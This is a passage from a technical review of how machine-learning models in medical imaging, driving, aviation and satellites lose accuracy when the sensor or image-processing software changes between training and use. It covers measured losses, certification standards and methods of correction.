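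A change in software alone can also matter. Hickman and colleagues cite a study by de Vries, which found that the number of women a system recalled for further tests varied with the software version on a single model of mammography machine. A hospital could therefore need a new decision threshold after an update, even if it keeps the same machine.

Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites a study of 107 prostate cancer patients at three Dutch centres with MRI scanners from three makers. Models that separated high-grade from low-grade cancer had an average AUROC of 0.75 on data from the training centre and 0.54 on data from the other two. The review attributes this drop to technical variability, but patients and local practice also differed between centres.

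### One slide, several scanners

A laboratory can run the same pathology slide, a thin slice of stained tissue on glass, through as many scanners as it likes without changing the tissue, the staining or the correct answer. Doctors can't easily put thousands of patients through five machines.

Performance hardly fell in one of the largest such tests. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline tumours, using 20,270 images from 4,305 patients and two scanner models. They scored it by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the pathologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. When they scanned the slides of one group of colorectal cancer patients on five scanners, the average Dice score ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6% across scanners,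 although at least three of them had supplied no training images.

That difference is small compared with the disagreement between pathologists. On a set of breast cancer slides, two pathologists' outlines agreed at 77%, and one pathologist's outlines agreed with his own from two years earlier at 91%. The difference is also small compared with the effect of changing the kind of sample. On small fragments of early bladder tumours, the same network found no tumour in 108 of 332 images that contained one.

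The result doesn't show what would happen to a single-source model, because the training images came from two scanners. Outlining a tumour may also be less sensitive to scanner differences than other tasks. The network uses images reduced to 1 micrometre per pixel, which probably removes some of the fine texture that varies between scanners.

Grading cells depends more on such detail. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested networks that grade how abnormal cells look, after training them on images from an Aperio scanner. It measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. On images from a Hamamatsu scanner, the score of a network for colour images fell from 0.71 to 0.39 on moderately abnormal tissue and from 0.44 to 0.14 on severely abnormal tissue. Two networks that used greyscale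 versions of the images improved on the severe class, to 0.37 and 0.45, but got worse on the others, so an average over the classes would partly hide these changes.

Many pathology tools now build on *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on huge numbers of slides that developers reuse for many tasks. Such varied training seems to remove the scanner's influence for some models, but not all. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue), used 112 cases that one hospital had stained and scanned on three scanners. For each foundation model, the researchers trained one classifier per scanner and tested all three on the same Aperio images, so any difference in accuracy had to come from training. When the training images came from one of the other scanners, accuracy dropped noticeably with four of the models, including CONCH and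 Virchow, but stayed high with TITAN and UNI-v2.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested a range of foundation models on images of the same specimens from six commercial scanners, and found that scanner bias weakened the tools built on those models. So a developer can't assume that a foundation model is robust to a change of scanner, but can choose one that has done well in a test like this.

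A model can be equally accurate on two scanners but make errors on different patients. If it is wrong about 5% of slides on each scanner, with no slide in common, one patient in ten would get a different answer on the other machine. Researchers can count these cases only if they scan the same tissue on both machines. *SCORPION* (2025) provides such scans for 480 tissue samples. The South Korean company Lunit scanned each sample on five scanners and aligned the images.

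### Two lidars on one roof

Street scenes change constantly, so researchers have to record them with both sensors at the same time to compare the sensors on the same scenes. Richter, Faion and colleagues did this at Bosch for *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022). They mounted 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne lidars in alternating positions on the roof of one car and drove 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. The experiments used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled objects. The scenes and labels were the same for both types of lidar, but the two were not mounted in exactly the same spot, so each covered some directions better than the other.

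The team trained one detector on each type of lidar and tested both detectors on both types. They published only ratios between the average precision scores. If the lowest score counts as 100, the ratios give roughly these values:

| | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 64 beams | 125 | 100 |
| Trained on 32 beams | 117 | 106 |

If a developer trained a detector on 64-beam lidar and then switched to 32 beams, its score would fall from 125 to 100. A detector trained on the 32-beam lidar would score 106, so 19 of the 25 points are lost because fewer beams give less information about each object. The other 6 are lost because the detector was trained on 64 beams instead of 32.

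In the opposite direction, the score of the detector trained on 32 beams rises from 106 to 117 when it gets 64-beam data, because each object returns more points. A detector trained on 64 beams scores 125. A developer who sees a model do better on a new sensor may conclude that sensor shift is not a problem, even though retraining would improve the model further.

Richter and colleagues also measured how many points objects must return, on average, for the detector to find half of them. On 32-beam data, the detector trained on that lidar needed 70 points and the one trained on 64 beams needed 98. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. If an object returns 70 points at 50 m, it returns 98 at about 42 m, so the detector trained on 64 beams would have to be about 8 m closer to be as reliable, a distance that a car at motorway speed covers in about a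 quarter of a second.

Without the absolute scores, nobody outside Bosch can tell whether a 6% difference separates two good detectors or two poor ones. The experiment also covers only one network design, and the results don't include the variation between repeated training runs, which matters when differences are as small as 6 or 7%.

### The same street from an SUV and a small car

In a simulator, researchers can vary the one property they want to study and keep everything else identical. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, some of them at Mercedes-Benz, did this for camera position in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025). They used the CARLA simulator to render 850 scenes through two sets of six cameras at once. One set was placed as on a typical sport utility vehicle (SUV), and the other as on a subcompact car, 50 cm lower and somewhat closer together. The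 cameras, traffic, weather and labels were the same for both sets. The resulting dataset is called CamShift.

The team trained six detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, once on each set of cameras. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the types of object, here in percent. All the scores in this table come from tests on the subcompact's images:

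| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |

When tested on the subcompact's images, detectors scored 18.5 points lower on average if they had been trained on the SUV's images instead. Detectors trained on the subcompact's images lost about as much on the SUV's. The subcompact's lower view is also slightly harder for every detector, because nearby cars block more of the street, but this accounts for only a further 3.4 points on average. So most of the fall comes from unfamiliarity with the view, whereas in the lidar experiment most of it came from the poorer sensor.

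The detectors also located the objects they did find less accurately. The average position error rose by 0.34 m, and for StreamPETR it doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 m. With an error of a metre, a detector can place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are actually in the road.

All six detectors use the known position and angle of each camera, so missing information about the cameras doesn't explain this. Embacher and colleagues think BEVFormer lost so much less than the PETR family because it uses that information differently. BEVFormer starts from a grid of places around the car, which stays the same when the cameras change. It calculates where each place appears in the images and collects the image features there. StreamPETR and PETR instead start from a list of candidate objects and repeatedly adjust their estimated positions in steps learned from training data, and these steps apparently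 fit the training cameras too closely. The explanation is reasonable, but the team did not test it by changing only this part of a detector.

The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to reduce the performance loss without collecting training data from a subcompact. The team fitted a three-dimensional model to each SUV recording using a *neural radiance field*, a network that learns what a scene looks like from any viewpoint. They then rendered each scene from the subcompact's camera positions and trained the detectors on these images. This cut the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8.

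The average overstates the gain for half of the detectors. StreamPETR, PETR and DETR3D gained between 13 and 28 points, while the other three gained less than 2, and BEVDet gained only 0.1. The detectors that had lost the most performance gained the most from the conversion. The method needs existing three-dimensional labels and about an hour and a half of computing per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. That is likely to be cheaper than labelling a new set of drives. However, both the original and the target images came from a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real recordings, with imperfect lenses and sensor noise.

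### Can a developer predict the loss from the camera layout?

A manufacturer with a dozen vehicle types can't run a full experiment for every pair. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to use the camera layout alone to estimate how hard a change of vehicle will be. The team, largely at Porsche, rendered the same 115 scenes in CARLA with 14 camera rigs (a rig is the full set of cameras on a vehicle). The vehicles range from a sports car to a fire engine. Five of the rigs are versions of a base rig with one property changed, such as the cameras' positions, angles or field of view.

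Their measure, Rig Contrastive Distance, first pairs each camera on rig A with one on rig B so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. For rigs with $N_A$ and $N_B$ cameras, of which the smaller number is $M$, it is

$$D=\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(\lambda_t\Delta t+\lambda_r\Delta r+\lambda_f\Delta f\right)+(1-\alpha)\frac{|N_A-N_B|}{\max(N_A,N_B)}$$

$\Delta t$ is the distance between the two paired cameras, $\Delta r$ the angle between their directions, and $\Delta f$ the difference in their fields of view. The last term penalises a difference in the number of cameras; going from eight to six, for example, gives 2/8. The team chose the weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to fit the losses they had measured between versions of the base rig, then checked the formula on other rigs.

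For three of the four detectors, the formula ranked the changes fairly well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured losses, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV. When Bader and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all four detectors, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.74. They call predictions of the actual loss unstable. A developer could use the formula to decide which rig to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

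The paper's conclusion that camera position matters most is doubtful. It is based on position having the largest weight, about 2.2 to 2.4, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for field of view. But the formula multiplies these weights by raw differences in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. If the field of view is in degrees, a change of 25 degrees contributes about as much for BEVDet as moving the camera by more than 2 m. The team's own check also casts doubt on the conclusion, because leaving out position barely changed the rankings for BEVDet and BEVFusion, while leaving out field of view cut their correlations to 0.33. Only PETR depended mainly on position.

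Field of view also caused the worst failures. BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view went outside the range they had trained on. The resulting change in focal length may explain why. One version of the base rig widens the cameras' field of view from 65 to 90 degrees but keeps the images 1,280 pixels wide, which reduces the focal length from about 1,005 to 640 pixels. A detector that in effect still used the old focal length would place objects at about 1.6 times their true distance.

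The four detectors scored low even on the rigs they were trained on, averaging 9 to 16% mAP. The detectors in CamShift, which were trained on nearly nine times as many scenes, reached 42 to 63%. A well-trained detector might lose less of its score on a new rig, or it might fit its training rig even more closely and lose more. Bader and colleagues also express each loss as a share of the score on the training rig, so their figures include any difference in difficulty between the two rigs.

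### Measured losses compared

One of the largest losses, StreamPETR's in CamShift, came from an experiment that changed only the camera positions, so badly matched datasets don't explain every large loss. Other losses are small, and several of those involve models trained on more than one camera or scanner. There is no typical figure that a developer can rely on, and published results may overstate the average loss because a team that wants to demonstrate a fix has reason to choose a sensor change that hurts performance.

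The last column of the table gives the score on the new sensor after a model has trained on data from that sensor. The difference between the last two columns shows how much performance is lost because the sensor is unfamiliar. For wrong referrals, lower is better.

| Sensor change | Held fixed | Measure | Score on training sensor | Score on new sensor | New sensor, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
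| KITTI to BDD street images | Task, number of images | Average precision | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| BDD to Cityscapes street images | Task, number of images | Average precision | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Topcon to Heidelberg eye scanner | Hospital, selection rules | Wrong referrals | 5.5% | 46.6% | 3.4% |
| Topcon to Zeiss eye scanner | Hospital | Wrong referrals | 5.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% |
| Hologic to GE mammography | Screening programme, labelling software | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
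| Hologic to Siemens mammography | Screening programme, labelling software | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.90 | Above 0.90, after training on all three makers |
| Aperio to Hamamatsu slide scanner, moderately abnormal tissue | Dataset, grading scheme | F1 | 0.71 | 0.39 | Not measured |
| Aperio AT2 to the worst of four other slide scanners, after training on two | The slides themselves | Dice | 84.6% | 82.9% | Not measured |
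| 64-beam to 32-beam lidar | Scenes, moment of recording | Relative average precision | 125 | 100 | 106 |
| 32-beam to 64-beam lidar | Scenes, moment of recording | Relative average precision | 106 | 117 | 125 |
| SUV to subcompact cameras, StreamPETR | Everything but camera position | mAP | 57.5% | 17.3% | 52.7% |
| SUV to subcompact cameras, BEVFormer-S | Everything but camera position | mAP | 59.5% | 48.8% | 56.6% |

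## What is gained by collecting data with the operational camera?

The surest way to avoid the losses described above is to record the training and test images with the operational camera, mounted where it will be in use. The model then never has to process images from a sensor it wasn't trained on, and the matched test measures the accuracy that matters for that system, as long as the scenes cover the ODD. Developers can easily lose this benefit by accident, because the software between the camera and the model is often different in the laboratory and the vehicle.

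### Which differences disappear

Collecting data with the operational camera keeps resolution, image shape, bit depth, colour and compression the same in training and in use. Any one of these can affect performance. Bit depth alone reduced the average precision of Liu and colleagues' simulated car detectors by up to 0.17.

Frame rate matters when a model compares successive frames. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 0.67 m between frames at 30 frames per second, and 2 m at 10 frames per second. If a model learned to estimate speed at 30 frames per second and does not receive the time between frames as an input, it would estimate the car's speed as 60 m/s at 10 frames per second.

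Lens geometry also matches, and so does viewpoint if the camera is in its final position. The focal length, height and tilt that a model learns from its training data are then correct in operation. Mounting the same camera on a different vehicle keeps the image format but changes the view, and in CamShift a change of view alone lowered detectors' scores by 18.5 points on average. A camera in its final position also records things that a developer might forget to specify, such as dirt on the windscreen in front of it.

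Labelled images from the operational camera are useful for testing even if the model was trained on another camera's images, because they let the developer estimate the model's error rate in use. The error bound in the first section assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. Collecting test images with the operational camera satisfies the part of this assumption that concerns the sensor, but the developer still has to choose representative scenes and avoid near-copies.

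### Squeezing, padding or cropping a frame

Image shape is a good example of a format mismatch. Many detectors take a square input, such as 640 × 640 pixels, while many cameras record widescreen frames of 1920 × 1080. The simplest code squeezes the frame into the square, multiplying widths by 640/1920, or 0.333, and heights by 640/1080, or 0.593. A round road sign 108 pixels across becomes an ellipse 36 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, and a runway edge that rises at 45 degrees in the frame rises at about 61 degrees in the square.

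The two common alternatives are padding and cropping. Padding shrinks the frame's width and height by the same factor and fills the remaining rows with a blank colour. Cropping cuts a square out of the middle of the frame and shrinks it.

| Method | The round sign becomes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | 36 × 64 pixels | The true shape |
| Padding | 36 × 36 pixels | 44% of the input is blank |
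| Cropping | 64 × 64 pixels | 44% of the frame's width |

A model can work with any of these methods as long as the method stays the same. If every training frame is squeezed in the same way, the model learns that round signs look like tall ellipses. But squeezing leaves a vertical focal length 1.78 times as long as padding does, so if the method changed from one to the other, a model that judges distance by an object's row in the image would be wrong by that factor. A model trained on squeezed frames and then given padded ones would place the road surface 30 m ahead at about 53 m.

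A mismatch can also arise when the resizing method stays the same but the frames have different shapes, as in the runway dataset LARD. Cappi and colleagues expect users to cut 300 rows from the top and bottom of its synthetic images to remove a watermark, which leaves 2448 × 2048 pixels. Squeezing these images into a square makes a circle 1.2 times as tall as it is wide, while squeezing the widescreen footage of real landings makes it 1.78 times as tall. A detector trained on the synthetic images would therefore receive real runways that are about one and a half times too tall for their width.

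### The same camera with different software

Developers usually train the model on large servers with general-purpose image libraries. The vehicle has a smaller computer, often with its own chip for decoding video. The two systems can process the same camera file and give the model different input values.

JPEG decoding is one cause of differences between training and operational images. The format stores each block of pixels as a mixture of cosine waves, which the decoder adds up to reconstruct the pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that some libraries use a faster, less exact version of this calculation, and that accuracy usually drops when the decoder changes after training. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce bit-identical output.

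Resizing can matter more. For *SysNoise* (2023), researchers at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and two universities trained a common network, ResNet-50, to classify everyday photographs. They trained it with one resizing method and tested it with others, using the image libraries Pillow and OpenCV. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel, while bilinear resizing blends several. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

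| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest-neighbour | Tested with OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| A random mixture of methods | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear method lost 4.4 points on nearest-neighbour images. It also lost 1.2 points when the team switched to OpenCV's bilinear method. When shrinking an image, Pillow averages all the original pixels that a new pixel covers, while OpenCV blends only the four nearest. An engineer who checked only the method's name would miss this difference, because the name is the same in both libraries.

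The size of the effect depends on the task. A car-and-object detector in the same study lost up to 3.2 of its 37.4 points of mAP when the resizing changed, but almost nothing when the decoder did. For networks that outline objects in street scenes, neither change cost as much as 0.1 points. A tiny network designed for a microcontroller lost up to 9.3 points from resizing, which is a warning for anyone who has to fit a model into a small onboard computer. (The study's largest figure for a detector, a loss of 10.7 points, also includes changes inside the network and in the processing of its output, so it overstates the effect of input processing.)

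Colour can also change in the decoder. Many decoding chips produce images in a format called NV12, which stores brightness for every pixel but colour only once for every four pixels. This halves the memory needed, from 24 to 12 bits per pixel, but converting the image back to red, green and blue does not restore the lost colour detail. In *SysNoise*, the conversion lowered the scores of conventional image networks by at most 0.3 points and those of some newer transformer networks by about 1 point.

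Programming mistakes can do more damage than any of this. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that failing to crop images as the model's developers had changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 points. OpenCV delivers colours in the order blue, green, red, while most other software uses red, green, blue. If the onboard code confuses the two, a red traffic light reaches the model as a blue one. The order of arithmetic steps can also matter. Pixel values arrive as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many networks take fractions between 0 and 1. If the code divides by 255 in whole-number arithmetic and converts to fractions afterwards, every value below 255 becomes 0.

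A matched test misses all of these errors if the test images go through the training code. Developers can catch them with a few checks:

- Save some unprocessed frames on the vehicle, run them through both the training code and the onboard code, and compare the numbers at the model's input pixel by pixel.
- Send a test picture with a circle, a pure red patch, a grey ramp and a fine grid through both. An ellipse reveals squeezing, a blue patch reveals swapped colours, missing steps in the ramp reveal a change in bit depth, and false patterns in the grid reveal a different resizing method.
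- Compare the time stamps of successive frames, to find a different frame rate or dropped frames.
- Record the decoder, crop, resizing method, number conversion and scaling, with the version of each library, and repeat the comparison when any of them changes.
- Run the whole test set through the final onboard software and hardware, and report that score.

If the onboard chip makes an exact match impossible, developers can decode the training images on the same chip or measure how much the difference changes the score.

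### The Dataset Definition Standard

The Dataset Definition Standard of 2020, which supplied the definitions of training, validation and test sets in the first section, gives advice on choosing a camera. It comes from the certification group of DEEL, a research project based at the institute IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse. Three of its numbered recommendations concern the acquisition chain:

- **REC 1:** collect data with an acquisition chain as close as possible to the operational one.
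- **REC 2:** validate the system on data from the actual operational chain.
- **REC 10:** identify the differences between the two chains and estimate their effect.

"As close as possible" is loose enough that a team with little money or time can argue that a borrowed dataset was the closest it could get. REC 2 has no such qualification. A team that follows the standard may therefore train on another camera's images but can't finish validation without images from the operational camera.

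When a team has only a few operational images, it should use them for testing before it uses any for training, since a model that performs badly on the new camera is much more dangerous if nobody knows about it. Even a small test set can expose a serious failure. De Fauw and colleagues tested their system on 116 patients scanned with a second type of eye scanner and found that it got nearly half of the referrals wrong.

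How hard it is to follow REC 10 depends on what has changed. An engineer can estimate the effect of a new decoder by running the same files through the old and new versions and comparing the scores. A new camera is harder to assess because the team needs recordings of the same scenes from both the old and new cameras. Richter and colleagues obtained such recordings for two types of lidar by putting both on one roof.

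The standard's developers called it a work in progress and wrote that how to make data representative needed more study. There appears to be no later edition, and two of the developers, Cyril Cappi and Laurent Gardes, still cited the original in their 2024 work on the runway dataset. That work also draws on a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which includes the question of whether a data source is suitable for its purpose. Cappi and colleagues take this to mean that synthetic images should be compared with images from a camera in real conditions.

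SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing the draft standard, aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

### A runway detector fitted to its own airports

The company Xwing went further and matched its training data to the individual runways that its aircraft would use. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes Xwing's runway detector, which finds the corners of the runway in a camera image. Conventional software then uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The company had a cargo airline with 35 Cessna Caravans and more than 400 flights a week, and was using the work to support its application for FAA certification of an autonomous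 cargo aircraft.

| Use | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | None | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

The synthetic images add conditions that are rare or dangerous in flight, such as bad weather, the sun in the field of view, and unsafe aircraft positions. The test set contains only real images. Xwing's proposed procedure lets an internal certification team set aside part of each new batch of flight data before the engineers see the rest. The engineers send their model to this team and receive only the results. The final scores come from the model as converted for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can round its parameters and change its output.

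Engineers normally try to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Durand and colleagues propose what they call "healthy" overfitting. They train on every runway the aircraft is expected to use, both at the 65 airports the airline serves and at alternates where a flight might divert. These runways make up 80% of the development data, and other airports supply the rest so that the model also learns to handle unfamiliar runways.

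The test has to match this plan. Xwing keeps all the images from one landing in the same set, but a runway can appear in both training and test images. The score therefore measures performance on new approaches to runways the model was trained on. Bougacha and colleagues split by airport because they wanted to know how a detector performs on runways absent from its training data. Each split suits its purpose, but Xwing's would give a misleadingly high score if the airline later added an airport without retraining the model. A runway can also change after training, for instance when an airport repaints the markings.

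The real test set is too small to show that the detector meets its safety requirement. Xwing set a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. If $n$ independent approaches all succeed, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the company would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. At 400 flights a week, its fleet would take about 75 weeks to fly them. The test set has 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights, and images from the same approach are far from independent.

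Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate with simulated approaches. Their algorithm concentrates on the distances and descent angles where the detector starts to fail, which takes far fewer trials than random sampling. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, or 58 times the limit. They suggest that a developer with such a result could improve the model or use it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Because the estimate could be wrong if the simulator is unrealistic, they also recommend checking it with real flights at the points the algorithm selected. So even a developer with plenty of real images may need another source of evidence about rare failures.

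Durand and colleagues do not name the camera or say whether all the flights used the same one. So their work is a clear example of matching the runways and testing on real images, but they do not measure how much Xwing gained by matching the camera.

### For and against a narrow match

Xwing's approach suits an operator that controls where its aircraft fly and what equipment they carry. Every real image is relevant to the task the model will perform, and the money the company saves on cameras it will never install can pay for more images of fog, darkness and unusual markings. The safety claim is also narrower, so the developer needs less evidence to support it.

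It is less clear that training only on the operational camera makes a model more accurate. *CamShift* compared training on the right cameras with training on the wrong ones, but developers often have to choose between the right camera alone and a mixture that includes it. In the resizing experiment of *SysNoise*, training on a mixture reduced accuracy on Pillow's bilinear images from 76.6% to 76.2%, but raised the lowest accuracy across six resizing methods from 72.1% to 75.8%. Training on a mixture of decoders did not measurably reduce accuracy.

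Bougacha and colleagues found that a runway detector trained on images from all five of their generators did best on average. It also had the most training images, which may explain part of its lead. In one case, leaving out Google Earth Studio improved the results on images from Microsoft Flight Simulator. None of these experiments mixed real cameras, so they only suggest that a developer would lose little accuracy by adding images from other cameras.

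Matching the data to one camera also provides no evidence about other hardware. Bougacha and colleagues trained several detectors on a single generator each, and the one trained on Google Earth Studio performed best on most of the other generators, but a team with only that generator could not have known this. Similarly, a team with one camera can't tell whether its model would still work after a change of supplier, and even new units of the same camera can differ from the old ones.

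Relying on data from one camera causes problems when the manufacturer stops making it. An approval that names the old camera may not cover its replacement, and test results from the old camera no longer describe the system in use. The training data also lose value. Durand and colleagues give a new sensor as one possible reason to remove old images from a dataset, and Xwing needed dozens of flights to collect such images.

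## What if the operational camera has produced no data yet?

A developer who chooses a new camera starts with no images from it. The developer has to train on *proxy data*, which come from another sensor or a simulator, and cannot validate the model on the operational camera until that camera is in use.

Developers can remove some of the differences in advance with software. The new camera's data sheet lists its resolution, image shape and colour bands, so they can resample and crop old images to match. It is much harder to predict how a particular unit will deviate from the design, or what launch and years of radiation will do to its lens. Proxy data can therefore have the right format and still differ from what the camera will record.

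The harm from a wrong guess about the camera's images depends on when the real ones arrive. A satellite that photographs the Earth can send some down after launch, and any mistakes before then mean lost pictures. An aircraft developer can record images during ordinary landings flown by a pilot. A spacecraft sent to repair a dead satellite gets its first close-up images during the approach, when an error could cause a collision.

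### Cloud detection on PhiSat-1

PhiSat-1 is a small European Space Agency satellite that tests machine learning in orbit. Its hyperspectral imager, HyperScout-2, records light in many narrow wavelength bands. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, and sending pictures of them uses scarce radio time. A neural network called CloudScout therefore labels each image as cloudy or clear on an onboard chip, and the satellite transmits only the clear ones.

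HyperScout-2 had no adequate dataset before launch, so CloudScout's developers trained the network on images from Sentinel-2, an established European Earth-observation mission. In *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, Du, Doan and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a substitution can reduce accuracy. They used the American satellite Landsat 9 as a stand-in for the new sensor because it already had images with cloud labels.

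The team cut the images from each satellite into about 2,000 squares of 512 × 512 pixels and labelled a square cloudy if clouds covered more than 70% of it. They trained CloudScout and a much larger standard network, ResNet50, with either three or eight of the bands that the two satellites share. (CloudScout uses three on PhiSat-1 because the software for its chip accepted no more.) The mission required at least 85% accuracy, with false positives (clear scenes labelled cloudy, which the satellite would discard) in at most 1.2% of all images.

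Each cell gives accuracy and then false positives, both in percent. All the detectors trained on Sentinel-2 data. The last two columns show results after two corrections, which the next part explains.

| Detector | Sentinel-2 | Landsat 9, no correction | Landsat 9, corrected with labels | Landsat 9, corrected without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout, 3 bands | 92.1 / 1.7 | 66.4 / 0.8 | 89.2 / 7.6 | 81.2 / 5.2 |
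| CloudScout, 8 bands | 92.4 / 4.5 | 52.0 / 48.0 | 90.0 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 34.8 |
| ResNet50, 3 bands | 93.1 / 4.1 | 90.8 / 1.6 | 88.4 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 5.2 |
| ResNet50, 8 bands | 93.8 / 2.4 | 56.8 / 43.2 | 95.2 / 1.2 | 70.8 / 27.6 |

The two versions of CloudScout made opposite errors. The three-band version missed clouds, so a satellite using it would waste radio time sending useless images but keep nearly all the good ones. The eight-band version's errors were all clear scenes labelled cloudy, and they made up 48% of the test set. A satellite using it would discard most of its usable images, and its operators might not notice because those images would never reach the ground.

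On Sentinel-2 images, the extra bands improved accuracy by less than one point. A developer who ran only a matched test would have seen a slight advantage in using eight bands, even though that choice greatly reduced accuracy on the other satellite. Du and colleagues don't explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that the two instruments can respond differently in each added band.

ResNet50 with three bands lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, and its false positives were just over the limit. The rounding of the percentages suggests that the test set had 250 images, in which case it exceeded the limit by a single image. This doesn't show that the larger network is safe to move between sensors. When Du and colleagues swapped the satellites, training on Landsat 9 and testing on Sentinel-2, the same design lost 7.0 points and its false positives rose from 4.4% to 12.1%. They also don't report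 how much results varied between repeated training runs of the original detectors, so some of these differences could be luck.

The comparison also mixes sensor shift with other changes. The two sets of images show different places, and their cloud labels come from different providers. A square covers about 10 km of ground on Sentinel-2 and 15 km on Landsat 9, so the same cloud looks a third smaller in the Landsat image. None of the four detectors met the limit on false positives even on Sentinel-2, so the new sensor was not the only reason they missed the mission's requirements. However, the team chose Landsat 9 partly because its bands resemble Sentinel-2's, and a new instrument such as HyperScout-2 could differ more.

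### Correcting the detector after launch

Once the satellite has sent down some images, people on the ground can label them and train the network further. Sending the updated network up is the difficult part, because many satellites receive data much more slowly than they send it. PhiSat-1's network was limited to 5 MB for this reason, while ResNet50 takes up 94 MB. ResNet50's size was not otherwise a problem. On the satellite processor that Du and colleagues tested, ResNet50 with three bands took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 seconds for CloudScout.

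Their solution is to change only a few of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight $\theta_k$, they calculate

$$F_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2,$$

where $L_j$ is a measure of the network's error on the $j$-th of $N$ labelled images from the new sensor. A large $F_k$ means that a small change to the weight has a strong effect on those errors. The team retrained the weights with the largest values, froze the rest, and counted only the retrained ones as data to transmit.

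For ResNet50, updating 1% of the weights worked about as well as updating all of them, whereas CloudScout needed 25%. But ResNet50 is a much larger model, so the updates are similar in size, at about 235,000 weights for ResNet50 and 323,000 for CloudScout. At four bytes per weight, that is roughly 0.9 and 1.3 MB, plus a list of which weights to replace.

With this correction, both eight-band detectors met the mission's requirements on Landsat 9. But their 1.2% false positives corresponds to only three images, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Neither three-band detector met the limit on false positives. CloudScout's accuracy recovered to 89.2%, but its false positives rose from 0.8% to 7.6%, so it missed fewer clouds but lost more clear images. In the opposite direction, from Landsat 9 to Sentinel-2, accuracy rose above 91% for all four detectors, but none met the false-positive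 limit.

The 1% refers to weights, not to the number of labelled images a team needs. Du and colleagues took their images from the pool of 2,000 labelled Landsat squares, but a new mission would have to download and label its own. It should also turn the filter off while collecting them, because if the satellite transmits only images that the detector labels clear, the ground team never sees the false positives and can't train the network to avoid them.

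An alternative is to correct the network on board without labels. Many networks contain layers that rescale internal signals using the average and spread recorded during training, and these values no longer fit when the sensor changes. A method called DUA updates them from the incoming images. Tent does the same, and also adjusts the layers' scale and offset to make the predictions more confident. DUA needed only 16 images to reach its best accuracy, but usually did slightly worse than Tent, whose results are in the last column of the table.

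Neither method brought any detector within the requirements. DUA reduced the accuracy of the three-band CloudScout trained on Landsat 9 from 77.2% to 72.0%. Tent has a weakness here, because a network that confidently labels every scene cloudy already satisfies its goal. Du and colleagues doubt that these methods are effective enough for missions with strict requirements. They also tried the methods on a desktop computer connected to the satellite processor, which shows that the software can run with such hardware but doesn't test it in orbit.

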